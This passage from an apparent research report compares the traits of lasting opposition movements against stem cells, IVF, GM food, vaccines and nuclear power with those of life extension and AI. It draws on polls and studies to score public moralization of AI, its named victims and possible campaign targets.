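| Trait | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victim | Absent | Critics cannot name anyone whom longer lives have wronged |
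| Breach of a sacred boundary | Partly present | Many people call life extension unnatural, but there is little sign that they would refuse it at any price |
| Imposed exposure | Absent | Nobody has to take a treatment |
| Dread | Absent | People worry about crowding and cost more than about a catastrophe |
| Benefits that its users do not feel | Partly present | Restored sight would be obvious to a patient, but slower ageing might not be |
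| Clear culprit | Partly present | Critics could blame companies and their billionaire backers, but not yet for any harm |
| Site or product to target | Absent | The research is scattered, and no proven anti-ageing product is on sale |
| Host organisation | Absent | Some religious leaders have expressed doubts, but no large body has taken up the cause |
| Political opening | Partly present | Legislatures control research money and clinic licences, but critics have made little use of this |

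## Which traits separate the lasting movements from the rest

Life extension has the fewest of the nine traits and has attracted no opposition movement. Counting traits is less helpful for the other technologies, because IVF shares most of its traits with embryonic stem cell research but met much weaker resistance. Which traits a technology has seems to matter as well as how many.

The table gives the scores for all six technologies. GM food has two rows because it fared so differently in Europe and the United States. "Part" means a trait is partly present.

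| Case | Victim | Sacred boundary | Imposed exposure | Dread | Unfelt benefits | Culprit | Target | Host | Opening | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cells (US) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Part | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Strong, since the 1990s |
| IVF (US) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Part | Yes | Part | Part | Weak, with a new faction since 2024 |
| GM food (Europe) | No | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong, about 30 years |
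| GM food (US) | No | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Part | Persistent but weaker |
| Vaccines (US) | Yes | Part | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Strong, modern groups since 1982 |
| Nuclear power (West Germany and US) | Part | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong at first, weaker after about 50 years |
| Life extension (US) | No | Part | No | No | Part | Part | No | No | Part | None |

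The four persistent movements each had a clear culprit and a full political opening. The weaker movements, against IVF and life extension, had only a partial culprit and lacked a full opening. Both patterns may be partly circular. European shoppers had little reason to know Monsanto's name until campaigners made the company the face of the industry, and a legislature is easiest to recognise as an opening after opponents have won a vote there.

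### Disputed scores

Some of these scores could reasonably be different. Opponents of GM food had a human face in Percy Schmeiser, a Canadian farmer whom Monsanto sued in 1998 over modified canola in his fields, and campaigners around the world took up his cause. But his losses came from a patent dispute, not from the food itself, and five European governments announced that they would block new GM crops before his case came to trial. So the score for GM food stays at "No".

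IVF's sacred boundary score is based on objections to destroying frozen embryos. Far fewer Americans object to IVF itself, so someone who scored the treatment as a whole might put "Part" or "No". IVF's "Part" for political opening is also debatable, because state legislatures have always been able to restrict clinics, and Louisiana did so in 1986. If that score were "Yes", political openings would no longer separate the strong movements from the weak ones.

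Vaccine opponents have the support of some churches and conservative groups, but parents founded the main American organisation themselves. Scoring vaccine opposition "Yes" for a host organisation would make a host look essential to every strong movement, although the vaccine case is the best evidence that it is not. The score for victims of nuclear power matters less, because the anti-nuclear movement had spread across both countries before Chernobyl and so did not need named victims to grow.

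### Five matched pairs

Comparing two similar cases with different outcomes is a better test than reading down the columns, because a feature both cases share cannot by itself explain the difference.

Stem cell research and IVF destroy the same kind of embryo, and neither exposes anyone to something they did not choose. Belief in the embryo's moral status is therefore not enough to explain the fight over stem cells. IVF may have faced less opposition because it benefits its users or because private funding spared American clinics an annual budget vote, but comparing the two technologies cannot show which reason mattered. Italy's restrictions on IVF also show that an obvious benefit does not always protect a technology.

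GM soy and engineered insulin both depend on moving genes between species, so gene transfer cannot be what provoked the campaign against soy. The remaining explanations are that patients feel the benefit of insulin and that they know what they are taking, whereas shoppers could not tell when they were eating modified soy. GM tomatoes help to separate these explanations. *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018) describes the Flavr Savr, a slow-softening tomato that went on sale in the United States in 1994. Its maker labelled it, handed out brochures on the genetic engineering, and printed a telephone number for questions. Demand held up, and the company failed to make a profit mainly because it was bad at growing and transporting fruit. British shoppers likewise bought clearly labelled GM tomato purée. Neither product had a medical benefit, which suggests that choice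 matters too. However, both went on sale before European opinion turned, and they might have done worse a few years later.

Europe and the United States had the same GM crops and companies, so neither can explain why European farmers grow so little. The remaining explanation is that European opponents had larger organisations and more governments that could block a crop. Public opinion is harder to rule out. Moral opposition is common on both sides of the Atlantic, but the surveys that show this date from 2013 or later. According to Mohorčich, American support for GM crops was as high as 73 per cent in 1995, and opposition rose by no more than eight points over the next five years. It rose faster in most of Europe. American politicians were therefore under less pressure when it mattered most.

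American opponents did win some disputes without help from politicians. Farmers gave up GM potatoes after restaurant and catering chains told them they feared campaigns against their French fries. Maize and soybeans mostly went into animal feed and processed food, where no single brand had as much to lose. A nervous retailer can therefore give campaigners an opening, much as a court or legislature can.

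England has tried both compulsory and voluntary vaccination. Protests grew when the government began to enforce compulsory vaccination strictly, and shrank after the conscience clause of 1898. The same act introduced a safer vaccine, so the decline alone does not prove that compulsion caused the protests. The MMR vaccine scare a century later is more informative because vaccination was voluntary by then. Coverage fell for several years, but no British movement gained much political power, so fear of side effects is not enough to explain a strong movement. Compulsion remains a possible explanation, although American opponents of vaccination also had an alliance with a political party, which British opponents lacked.

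France and West Germany are the clearest pair because the relative strength of their anti-nuclear movements reversed, which a fixed national character cannot explain. Koopmans and Duyvendak note that in the 1970s French opponents of nuclear power mobilised more people than any other European movement. By the end of the 1980s, Germans were leading the few protests that still took place at French reactors. Between 1975 and 1989, protests drew about 26,000 participants per million inhabitants in West Germany and 9,000 in France.

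The quality of the arguments does not explain the difference either. French critics were the first to argue that nuclear power would lead to a police state, which they called *électrofascisme*, but the idea caught on in Germany and not in France. The remaining explanation is that German protesters had some prospect of winning, whereas the French lost theirs when the Socialists kept building reactors after 1981.

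### Victims and sacred values

Every lasting movement could point to somebody who had not consented. Opponents of GM food, vaccines and reactors could complain on their own behalf or their child's, while opponents of stem cell research spoke for the embryo. An identifiable victim may be important when the technology does not affect the objectors themselves, since stem cell research is the only technology in the table that provoked a lasting movement without exposing the public to anything. But a victim is neither necessary nor sufficient for a lasting movement. European opponents of GM food built a strong one without any identifiable victim, and opponents of IVF can name the same embryo as opponents of stem cell research.

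Describing something as sacred is not enough either. Leon Kass defended the natural lifespan as sacred for years and gained readers, but no campaign formed. IVF is a stronger example if its disputed score is right. GM crops are an example even if that score is wrong, because American farmers planted them widely although nearly half of the people Scott and colleagues surveyed were absolutist opponents.

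Sacred values may do more to explain how long opposition lasts once it exists. American opposition to embryonic stem cell research has been much steadier than opposition to nuclear energy, which depended more on judgements about safety and need. This is only one comparison, and it concerns public opinion, not the strength of organisations.

### Organisation and politics as a rival explanation

Many sociologists would look at organisations and political institutions before the technology itself. They have good evidence that a grievance is rarely enough to produce a movement. In *Putting Social Movements in their Place* (2012), Doug McAdam and Hilary Boudet compared 20 American communities where companies had proposed energy projects with serious environmental risks. Each community had a site to picket, a company to blame, a risk that residents had not chosen and a formal federal review where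 they could object.

McAdam reports that only one community produced a movement (*What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?*, in the Sabin-Aspen Vaccine Science & Policy Group's *Meeting the Challenge of Vaccine Hesitancy*, 2020). There were 28 protests, 24 of them in that community, and police arrested nobody. In almost a third of the communities, people came to welcome the project because of the jobs. A technology can therefore have several of the nine traits and still meet little resistance.

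Large protests do not guarantee results either. In a chapter of *Resistance to new technology* (Bauer, 1995), the sociologist Dieter Rucht scored 16 countries on the scale and disruptiveness of their anti-nuclear protests. He compared the reactor capacity each had ordered or begun building by 1974 with the capacity it had in 1988. France had the second-highest protest score and ended up with two and a half times as much capacity as it had under way in 1974. Norway and Italy had little protest and ended up with none. West Germany, which had the most protest, completed as much as it had under way in 1974, so its movement did more to prevent later reactors than to stop those already planned. The protest scores are Rucht's rough estimates, but the differences are too large for small errors to matter.

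Kolb found in his study of 18 wealthy countries that political openings mattered in different ways depending on what the movement wanted. This makes sense, because a court may be able to delay a new reactor but have no power to close one that is running legally.

The rival view is less successful at explaining how movements begin. *Fifty Cases of Political Contention* records whether any of four changes contributed to each of fifty movements and revolts: wider access to the political system, divisions within the elite, allies within the elite, or less repression. In nineteen cases, none of them did. These include the American anti-nuclear movement of the early 1970s and the Californian anti-abortion movement after 1973. In the Californian case, according to the table, a "moral shock" led large numbers of people to join without being recruited by others. The coding is coarse, since one researcher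 usually judged each case from one or two books. It also counts only political opportunities that had recently expanded, so a movement that relied on long-established courts could still be recorded as having none.

Politics also cannot explain why people in one country organise against some technologies and ignore others, because opponents of each can use the same courts and legislature. Writing in the same volume as Rucht, the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin compared American reactions to computers and biotechnology in the early 1990s. She thought computers posed a real threat to privacy and gave employers and companies new power over people, but no organised resistance had formed. Biotechnology drew protests from small farmers and animal rights groups, who obtained a halt to animal patents from April 1988 to December 1992.

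Nelkin's explanation involves both the technology and the organisations. People whose personal data had been abused were scattered and hard to bring together, while farmers and animal advocates already belonged to groups with a stake in biotechnology. She also thought that fears about health and tampering with nature moved Americans more than privacy did, regardless of what they told pollsters. Privacy campaigns have grown since then, so her contrast was not permanent. But her account shows why a movement's chance of finding a host organisation depends partly on the technology itself. Churches opposed stem cell research because it destroyed embryos, and they had no comparable reason to oppose glaucoma treatments.

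The matched pairs cannot settle whether technology or politics matters more, because each pair holds one of them roughly constant. Comparing two technologies in one country shows the effect of the technology, and comparing one technology in two countries shows the effect of politics. Together, the pairs suggest that a technology's traits help determine whether people organise against it, while the political setting helps determine how strong the opposition becomes and whether it changes policy.

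### Harrison's estimates of the effect of protest

Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, tried to measure how much protest has restrained technologies. For each case, he estimated how much more likely protests had made the outcome. If he thought a ban had a 60 per cent chance with protests and a 20 per cent chance without them, for example, the effect would be 40 percentage points. He spent two to five hours on most cases. For a separate study of GM crops, he spent 70 to 80 hours researching and surveyed six historians.

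| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Britain's stronger climate targets in 2019 | 40 to 70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment related to reflecting sunlight away from the Earth | 30 to 60 |
| Europe's moratorium on GM crops | 30 to 50 |
| President Reagan's shift towards nuclear arms control in the 1980s | 20 to 40 |
| Germany's closure of its reactors after 2011 | 10 to 30 |
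| The first national bans on CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer | 5 to 25 |
| Kazakhstan's decision to give up nuclear weapons in the 1990s | 5 to 15 |

These figures are personal judgements, and another researcher could reach very different ones from the same history. Harrison admits he may have overlooked important factors. He also discloses that he had taken part in several protests against AI, and says he tried to limit the effect on his work. His choice of cases is a bigger problem than his sympathies, because he looked for technologies that protesters might have helped to restrain. His list therefore cannot show how often protest fails.

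Harrison also concludes that accusations of injustice mobilise people better than warnings about risk. He argues that newspapers covered SCoPEx heavily because they could present it as a contest between the Indigenous Saami people and a rich American university backed by Bill Gates. Similarly, opponents of GM food attacked one company, Monsanto, which some called "Monsatan", and talked more about what was acceptable than about what was dangerous.

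A 1982 experiment gives this some support. William Gamson and two colleagues paid 33 groups of people to discuss community standards on camera. As McAdam describes it, the participants gradually realised that an oil company was using them to collect statements against a petrol station owner whose business it wanted to take away. Slightly fewer than half resisted. In Gamson's view, their discomfort turned into a shared decision to act because they came to see the situation as an injustice.

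Neither Harrison nor Gamson compared appeals to injustice with appeals to risk, so they cannot show which works better. The two are also hard to separate in practice. Residents near a planned reactor feared an accident and resented the utility for putting them in danger without their agreement. Harrison's conclusion is plausible because an accusation of injustice gives people someone to blame, and every persistent movement in the comparison had a clear culprit.

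### Limits of the comparison

Six technologies are too few to test nine traits properly. Even if each trait were simply present or absent, there would be 512 possible combinations, and the table has only seven rows. Many different rules would therefore fit the outcomes equally well. For example, a lasting movement might need a clear culprit and a political opening, or it might need somebody who did not consent and a benefit that most users do not feel.

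The scores also rely on hindsight. Anyone who scores these technologies knows which ones provoked a movement, and may be more likely to see a culprit in those cases. The traits come partly from the history of the same movements, so a good fit is weaker evidence. The cases are also not fully independent. Anti-abortion groups fought both stem cell research and IVF, and the German Greens opposed both reactors and GM crops.

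The most serious weakness of this comparison is that it includes too few forgotten controversies. McAdam warns that researchers who study only famous movements will exaggerate how common movements are and misjudge what causes them. Only one of his 20 communities produced a movement, but at least four of the six technologies here did. IVF and life extension provide some contrast, as do insulin and Nelkin's account of computers. A fairer test would choose technologies when they were new, score them before anyone knew the outcome, and include dozens that people complained about for a year and then accepted.

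### How movements start, last and fade

Movements often start after a trigger event, but people have to interpret it as a threat. In McAdam's account, they usually do this within an existing group, and someone then has to persuade the group that the threat is its business. His example is the bus boycott in Montgomery, Alabama, where black ministers told their congregations that staying off segregated buses was part of their duty as Christians. They had planned a one-day protest, and between 90 and 95 per cent of black passengers took part. McAdam thinks the movement could have died there if only half had taken part.

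When mad cow disease discredited official assurances about food, Greenpeace and other groups were ready to turn that distrust against GM soy. American parents who blamed the DPT vaccine had no such group until a television programme in 1982 brought them together. So a trigger event can sometimes make up for the lack of a host organisation.

To last, a movement needs reasons to keep meeting after the first excitement. Partial success seems to work better than victory or defeat. Koopmans and Duyvendak explain that success makes people believe in protest, but movements tend to win their easiest battles first. Dutch campaigners blocked new reactors, then lost momentum when they tried to close the two already running. Repeated decisions also help. Congress votes on embryo research every year, American state legislatures can reopen vaccine exemptions in any session, and each German reactor needed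 its own licence. openDemocracy lists local roots first among seven reasons for the German movement's endurance, because people in many towns had their own dispute. Host organisations can also keep staff and members occupied with other work until the subject returns to the news.

Movements fade for several reasons, few of which require opponents to change their minds. The French anti-nuclear movement lost hope, and the British conscience clause removed the grievance that had drawn the largest crowds. Governments can also remove the target of protest, as the Swiss government did in October 1986, six months after Chernobyl, when it postponed a controversial reactor at Kaiseraugst. Koopmans and Duyvendak believe this prevented a further revival of protest. Reprogrammed adult cells made the stem cell dispute less urgent, but most organisations that had opposed the research survived, and some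 were ready to respond when NIH reopened the question in 2026.

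## How far AI has these traits

Most campaigns against AI are less than ten years old, so nobody knows yet whether they will last. This makes AI a fairer test of the nine traits than the older technologies, because the scores can't be adjusted to fit the outcome. AI is also harder to score, because the term covers chatbots, image generators, software that screens job applicants and weapons that choose their own targets, and people judge these uses very differently.

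### How many people object on moral grounds

The most direct evidence comes from *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, by the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues. The paper applies tests to AI similar to those in the surveys of absolutist opposition to GM food. Yoel Inbar, one of her co-authors, also worked on those surveys.

The researchers first examined 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found about as much moral language in those about AI as in those about GM food and vaccines. The comparison is demanding because the period includes the disputes over COVID-19 mandates. Moral language surged after the image generator DALL-E and the chatbot ChatGPT launched, most sharply in the weeks after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

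Headlines are written by journalists, so they aren't evidence of what the public believes, and American journalists may be unusually wary of AI. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared 12,924 English-language news articles from North America, China, India and the Middle East, and found that the North American ones were biased towards caution.

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. The share who opposed a use ranged from 6 to 44 per cent. Most opponents said that they would still oppose the use if it proved beneficial, that a little of it was as wrong as a lot, and that it would be wrong in any society. An earlier version of the paper covered four uses. Most opponents of AI art, AI companions and AI legal tools disregarded risks and benefits. The fourth use, chatbots, appears to have been the exception.

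These figures suggest that AI has provoked less absolutist opposition than GM food. Even if every opponent of the least popular AI use had been an absolutist, absolutists would have made up 44 per cent of respondents, slightly less than the 46 per cent who were absolutist opponents of genetic engineering in 2013. But the earliest of the AI surveys dates from 2024 or before, and American opinion of AI has worsened since.

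The researchers also found that one underlying attitude explained people's answers about all the uses. People who objected to one use tended to object to others, and a statistical model with a single score for each person fitted the answers best. A person might oppose AI art because it imitates living artists, and AI in court because it makes mistakes. If people formed such judgements separately, their view of one use would reveal little about their view of the other.

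Finally, the team invited earlier participants back, some after 75 days and some after 573, for a grading task in which using AI would have benefited them. Use of AI was 42 per cent lower with an increase of one standard deviation in how strongly participants had moralized it, which is roughly the difference between an average respondent and one more opposed than five in six others.

The long gap is a strength of the study because a refusal in the grading task cannot have caused an attitude measured 573 days earlier. But the study did not randomly assign people to moralize AI. People who moralized it may also have had less practice with it or less confidence in its accuracy, and either could explain why they avoided it. Refusing a chatbot's help with a short task is also much easier than joining a campaign.

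It is also unclear whether the single underlying attitude is a moral conviction about AI, distrust of technology companies or a general wariness of anything new, which the students in Royzman and colleagues' study seemed to show. Opponents of AI typically gave practical reasons, such as errors or wasted resources. The researchers take the pattern as evidence that moral feeling lies behind these arguments, but people can sincerely believe that something is both wrong and harmful.

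### Whether moral objections harm the debate

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues worry that people will miss out on AI's benefits if its supporters answer moral concerns only with practical arguments. In June 2026 Oldemburgo de Mello raised a related worry in *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most*. Her co-author Michael Inzlicht complained in his introduction to the essay that people sometimes refuse to examine their strong opinions about AI. If the most committed critics will neither use AI nor discuss it with those who do, other people will write the rules, and they may know less about what can go wrong.

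One reply is that some objections should not depend on benefits. People who oppose torture do not reconsider whenever someone describes a case where it would be useful. Similarly, if an illustrator objects that a company trained its model on her work without permission, better pictures would not resolve her complaint. Moral conviction is also one of the few political resources critics have, because they have far less money than AI companies and people with strong moral convictions are more likely to vote and campaign.

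Oldemburgo de Mello accepted part of this reply in August. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, she agreed that a principled objection to AI could be reasonable, but asked whether it is, given what is known about AI and about how people moralize. The answer probably depends on the use. One can reasonably hold that no machine should decide to kill someone, however accurate it is. An absolute rule against using AI to search for new drugs is much harder to defend. If people reject both uses because of a single attitude, they are probably not judging each on its merits.

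### Which uses people accept

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, studied how acceptance varies between uses instead of between people. They listed 100 ways to use or treat AI and recruited 600 Americans, representative by age, sex and politics, of whom 589 gave usable answers. Each participant saw 12 of the uses and ticked any of five descriptions that applied: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability. They then rated how acceptable each use was from 1 to 7. Average ratings ranged from 1.31 for letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant.

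The five descriptions accounted for 91.4 per cent of the variation in these averages when the researchers predicted each use's rating from the other uses. Risk and benefit alone accounted for 69.6 per cent, so people also seem to care about honesty, naturalness and whether someone will answer for mistakes. Benefit was an especially strong predictor for personal uses, and reduced accountability mattered most for uses by organisations.

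The 91.4 per cent figure probably overstates how well the qualities explain the judgements, because the same people ticked the descriptions and rated the uses. Someone who dislikes a use may call it dishonest and unnatural for that reason. To check this, the researchers averaged the descriptions given by people who accepted a use with those given by people who rejected it. The five qualities then predicted 46.6 per cent of the variation, which is still substantial but about half the original figure. The averages also obscure disagreement between individuals, since differences between uses accounted for only 36.7 per cent of the variation in individual ratings.

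People also distinguish between uses that require much the same technology. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes research in which people judged others harshly for using AI for social tasks, because it suggested they cared less. They were far less critical of using AI to write code or organise a schedule.

These results are compatible with the single attitude toward AI that Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found. People differ in how hostile they are to AI in general, but they can still agree that using it for nuclear launch decisions is worse than using it for customer service.

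### What people treat as sacred

The embryo disputes involved killing, which many people would not accept whatever the benefits. The nearest equivalent for AI is letting a machine make a decision that only a human should make.

Pope Leo XIV has given this concern religious authority. In May 2026 he published his first encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching, titled *Magnifica Humanitas* ("magnificent humanity"). Newsweek describes its subject as the protection of the human person in the age of AI. According to Catholic World News, Leo told AI scientists in an address on 30 October that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, and that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. On this account, the human person is special partly because only a person can be responsible for such a decision.

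Leo called for institutions to put ethical principles into practice, not for a ban on AI. His predecessors were stricter about IVF, which *Donum Vitae* rejected even when no embryo died. A Catholic could meet all of Leo's demands about oversight and still use a chatbot every day.

In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) tested how far a similar principle influences opinion on military AI. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people for the study in January 2026, 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, Britain, China, Taiwan, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. Three uses involved lethal force and three did not, and within each group the uses left progressively less to human judgement.

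The six uses included analysing satellite images and suggesting targets for air strikes. The least popular in every country was a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention, but its average rating fell below 4, the midpoint of the scale, only in Britain (3.89).

Jungherr and colleagues also asked people whether they agreed, for example, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Agreement with such statements predicted lower support for the fully autonomous weapon (a standardised coefficient of −0.17) but not for military AI as a whole (−0.02). Believing that AI benefits society predicted support much more strongly, even for the autonomous weapon (0.74). Unexpectedly, people who saw greater risks in AI supported military AI slightly more, perhaps because they feared that rival countries would have it.

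The principle therefore has a narrow effect on public opinion. The survey may understate opposition to autonomous weapons, since its example was defensive. It also did not ask whether opponents would accept a weapon that killed fewer civilians. Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, registered an experiment to test whether improvements like this change people's minds. They planned to offer about 1,500 Americans AI weapons or AI judges that improved on the existing system by amounts rising from 1 to 100 per cent, and to count the people who refused every time.

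### Victims, human and artificial

Opponents of AI can already name victims, because several families have blamed chatbots for a relative's death. In principle, AI systems could become victims too. Campaigners could speak for machines that might be sentient, meaning able to have experiences such as pain, just as opponents of stem cell research speak for embryos.

Americans are becoming less receptive to the idea that AI deserves moral concern. *Americans Don't Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (Gault, 2026) reports on a survey repeated since 2021 by the Sentience Institute, a non-profit that wants people to extend moral concern to more beings. Only 31 per cent supported legal rights for AI, and 85 per cent wanted sentient AI to be subservient to humans. The share who thought AI deserved respectful treatment fell from about 75 per cent in 2021 to 63 per cent. In the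 study by Eriksson and colleagues, participants found it fairly acceptable (5.24 out of 7) for an organisation to shut down an AI that claimed to be conscious and asked to go on existing. If a movement draws on named victims, they will almost certainly be human.

### AI that people did not choose

Although people choose to open a chatbot, they often encounter AI elsewhere without choosing to. Of the 100 uses in Eriksson and colleagues' list, customer service without any human involvement was among the five that participants had the most experience with. A customer who wants a refund, for example, may have to deal with an AI system first.

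Managers can introduce AI whether or not their staff want it, and people can lose work to it without using it. In February and March 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 US citizens. Of those with jobs, 41 per cent were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Half of Democrats were worried, compared with about a third of Republicans.

Some of this exposure is welcome. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) surveyed workers about 844 tasks in their own occupations and found that they wanted AI to take over some of them, mainly to free up time for more valuable work. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with experience of a particular use also tended to find it more acceptable, though the median correlation was lower for uses by organisations (0.21) than for personal ones (0.34). This may be because people mind AI more when somebody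 else decides to use it, or because they get less out of an employer's system than out of their own.

No government requires adults to use AI the way states require vaccines for school. The pressure to use it comes from thousands of employers and companies, so no single law could remove the grievance, as Britain's conscience clause did over vaccination in 1898.

### Fear of losing control

AI has many of the qualities that Slovic's respondents dreaded in nuclear power. It is new and hard to understand, and some of its developers warn that people could lose control of it.

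Fear of losing control of AI is widespread in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. Eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans. In the Sentience Institute's survey, more than 82 per cent expected sentient machines to harm humans, up from 69 per cent in 2021.

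Neither question measures how frightened people are. Someone can want human control of AI as a precaution, much as they want brakes on a train, without expecting a catastrophe. Dread can also fade when the feared disaster does not happen, as it seems to have for many Americans who once opposed nuclear power.

### A billion users

More than a billion people use AI, and many of them notice the benefit immediately. In this respect AI is much more like IVF than like GM soy or vaccines. If familiarity and useful results were enough to prevent a movement, opposition to AI should be shrinking.

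Gallup found that the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27 per cent in 2024 to 36 per cent in 2025 and 47 per cent in 2026. They became more negative even as they became more familiar with AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that more adults expected AI to have a bad effect on them than a good one, and more expected it to harm society than to help it.

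This seems to conflict with Eriksson and colleagues, who found that people with more experience of AI were more accepting of it (a correlation of 0.22). Both findings can be true if opinion is getting worse from year to year among users and non-users alike, but users still like AI more at any given time. The gap may arise partly because people who dislike AI avoid using it. The correlation therefore does not show that wider use will make people more accepting of AI.

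Most chatbot users have less to lose than IVF patients. Alabama's patients went to the state capitol because the court ruling had interrupted their attempts to have a child. According to Pew, Americans use chatbots mostly for searching and for work, and one in ten uses them for emotional support. Most people would find losing a search tool annoying rather than devastating. And while IVF mainly affects the family who chose it, people who enjoy a chatbot may still worry about their job, their children and the news they read.

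Users can also object to how companies make or sell a product without giving it up. At least a quarter of Americans approve of IVF but disapprove of destroying the embryos. Similarly, a student who uses a chatbot for essays may support a law against chatbots that pose as friends. The benefits users feel are therefore more likely to protect AI from a general ban than from narrower restrictions.

Opinion is also more favourable elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on surveys from more than 30 countries. In most of them, majorities said that AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, although nervousness was growing. People in Southeast Asia were the most optimistic, and North Americans and Europeans were more sceptical. A lasting movement is therefore more likely to start in rich Western countries than to appear everywhere at once.

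### Slowing AI, fearing it and stopping it

Polls on AI can seem to contradict one another because they ask about different things.

| Subject | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 64% of Americans say AI is developing too quickly, 8% too slowly | Labow |
| Harm to society | 47% of Americans aged 18 to 29 say AI does more harm than good | Gallup |
| Harm from sentient AI | More than 82% of Americans expect sentient machines to harm humans | Gault |
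| A ban on sentient AI | 68.9% of Americans support a global ban on developing it | Gault |
| Particular uses | 6 to 44% of Americans oppose each use | *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* |

People who say AI is moving too fast may want very different things, from another six months of testing to closing AI companies down. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said AI was moving too fast. A quarter of adults thought the pace was about right.

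The result on sentient AI does not show that two-thirds of Americans want to give up AI. A ban on sentient machines would not affect today's chatbots unless regulators decided that the chatbots were sentient. Respondents also only had to agree with a statement, which tends to produce higher support than having to choose between alternatives.

Anyone who wanted to abolish AI would presumably oppose every use of it. Only 6 per cent opposed the least controversial use in the moralization study, so abolitionists were probably a very small group at the time of the surveys. That figure is weak evidence about support for a halt on training stronger models, because a person can accept existing AI and still fear what comes next. Americans made a similar distinction after Three Mile Island, when far more supported a temporary halt than wanted every reactor closed for good.

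### One target or many

*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) argues that "AI" does not name one kind of technology. People use the word for mathematical methods, particular products, whole industries and machines that do not exist. Protesters' posters show killer robots, surveillance cameras and statistics about how much water chatbots use. After vandals attacked Mila, a research institute in Montreal, its walls read "BURN THE DATA CENTERS".

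They think this vagueness helps the companies, because treating AI as a single being with a will of its own makes the product look powerful and distracts from the people who build and sell it. They call the result a moral panic, meaning public outrage out of proportion to the actual harm, and consider it unusual because executives are among those spreading the alarm. Laws that try to govern "AI" as a whole must therefore fail.

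The point about blame is good, because every persistent movement among the earlier cases had a clear culprit, and nobody can sue "the algorithm" or vote it out. The other points are less convincing. A warning may help sell a product and still be correct. Legislators regulate medicines, which have little in common chemically, by use and risk, and they can do the same with AI.

A vague target can help a movement recruit. The European campaign against GM food brought together groups with different complaints, and AI could unite artists, parents, workers and residents near data centres in the same way. The industry's structure also makes the uses of AI harder to separate than those of genetic engineering. Shoppers could reject modified soy without thinking about the drug companies that made engineered insulin. But a single AI company can sell much the same model to programmers, lonely teenagers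 and armies, so anger about one use can easily spread to the others.

Such a coalition would be hard to hold together. Parents may stop campaigning once companies protect children, and programmers who fear for their jobs may not object to medical AI. Jacy Reese Anthis, a researcher on the Sentience Institute's survey, asked whether people can recognise how varied AI is and "support one but ban the other". Evidence from Eriksson and colleagues suggests that most people already can, at least when someone describes the uses one by one.

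A committed minority therefore probably sees AI as a single target, while everyone else judges its uses separately. The minority could sustain an organisation that opposes AI in general, since people who object to one use tend to object to others. But to win majorities, that organisation will usually have to campaign against something specific, such as autonomous weapons or chatbots for children.

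### Score on the nine traits

The scores below are for AI as a whole in the United States in 2026. They are closest to those for vaccines, differing only on dread and felt benefits. AI also has the clear culprit and the full political opening that the persistent movements shared. But no party has made AI its own issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent the Republicans and 39 per cent neither.

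| Trait | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victim | Present | Families have named relatives whom they believe chatbots harmed |
| Breach of a sacred boundary | Partly present | Many people reject particular uses whatever the benefits, but few reject all AI |
| Imposed exposure | Present | Employers and companies use AI on people who did not ask for it |
| Dread | Present | Large majorities worry about human control, though polls do not show how intensely |
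| Benefits that its users do not feel | Partly present | Chatbot users notice the benefit, but people whose employer or bank uses AI may not |
| Clear culprit | Present | A few well-known companies build the leading models, and most Americans have little trust in businesses to use AI responsibly |
| Site or product to target | Present | Opponents can boycott a chatbot or picket a data centre, which many Americans would not want nearby |
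| Host organisation | Partly present | The Catholic Church and other established bodies want limits, but opposing AI as a whole is not their main cause |
| Political opening | Present | Courts, state legislatures and local councils can all restrict some part of the industry |

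## Children and AI chatbots: opposition with named victims

The best-known victims in the dispute over AI are two American teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. Each died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, and their parents sued the companies behind the chatbots. Their cases helped produce new state laws and changes to the chatbots. Parents' groups with wider complaints persuaded New York City to keep AI tools away from younger pupils, and Los Angeles blocked them for all pupils.

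### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

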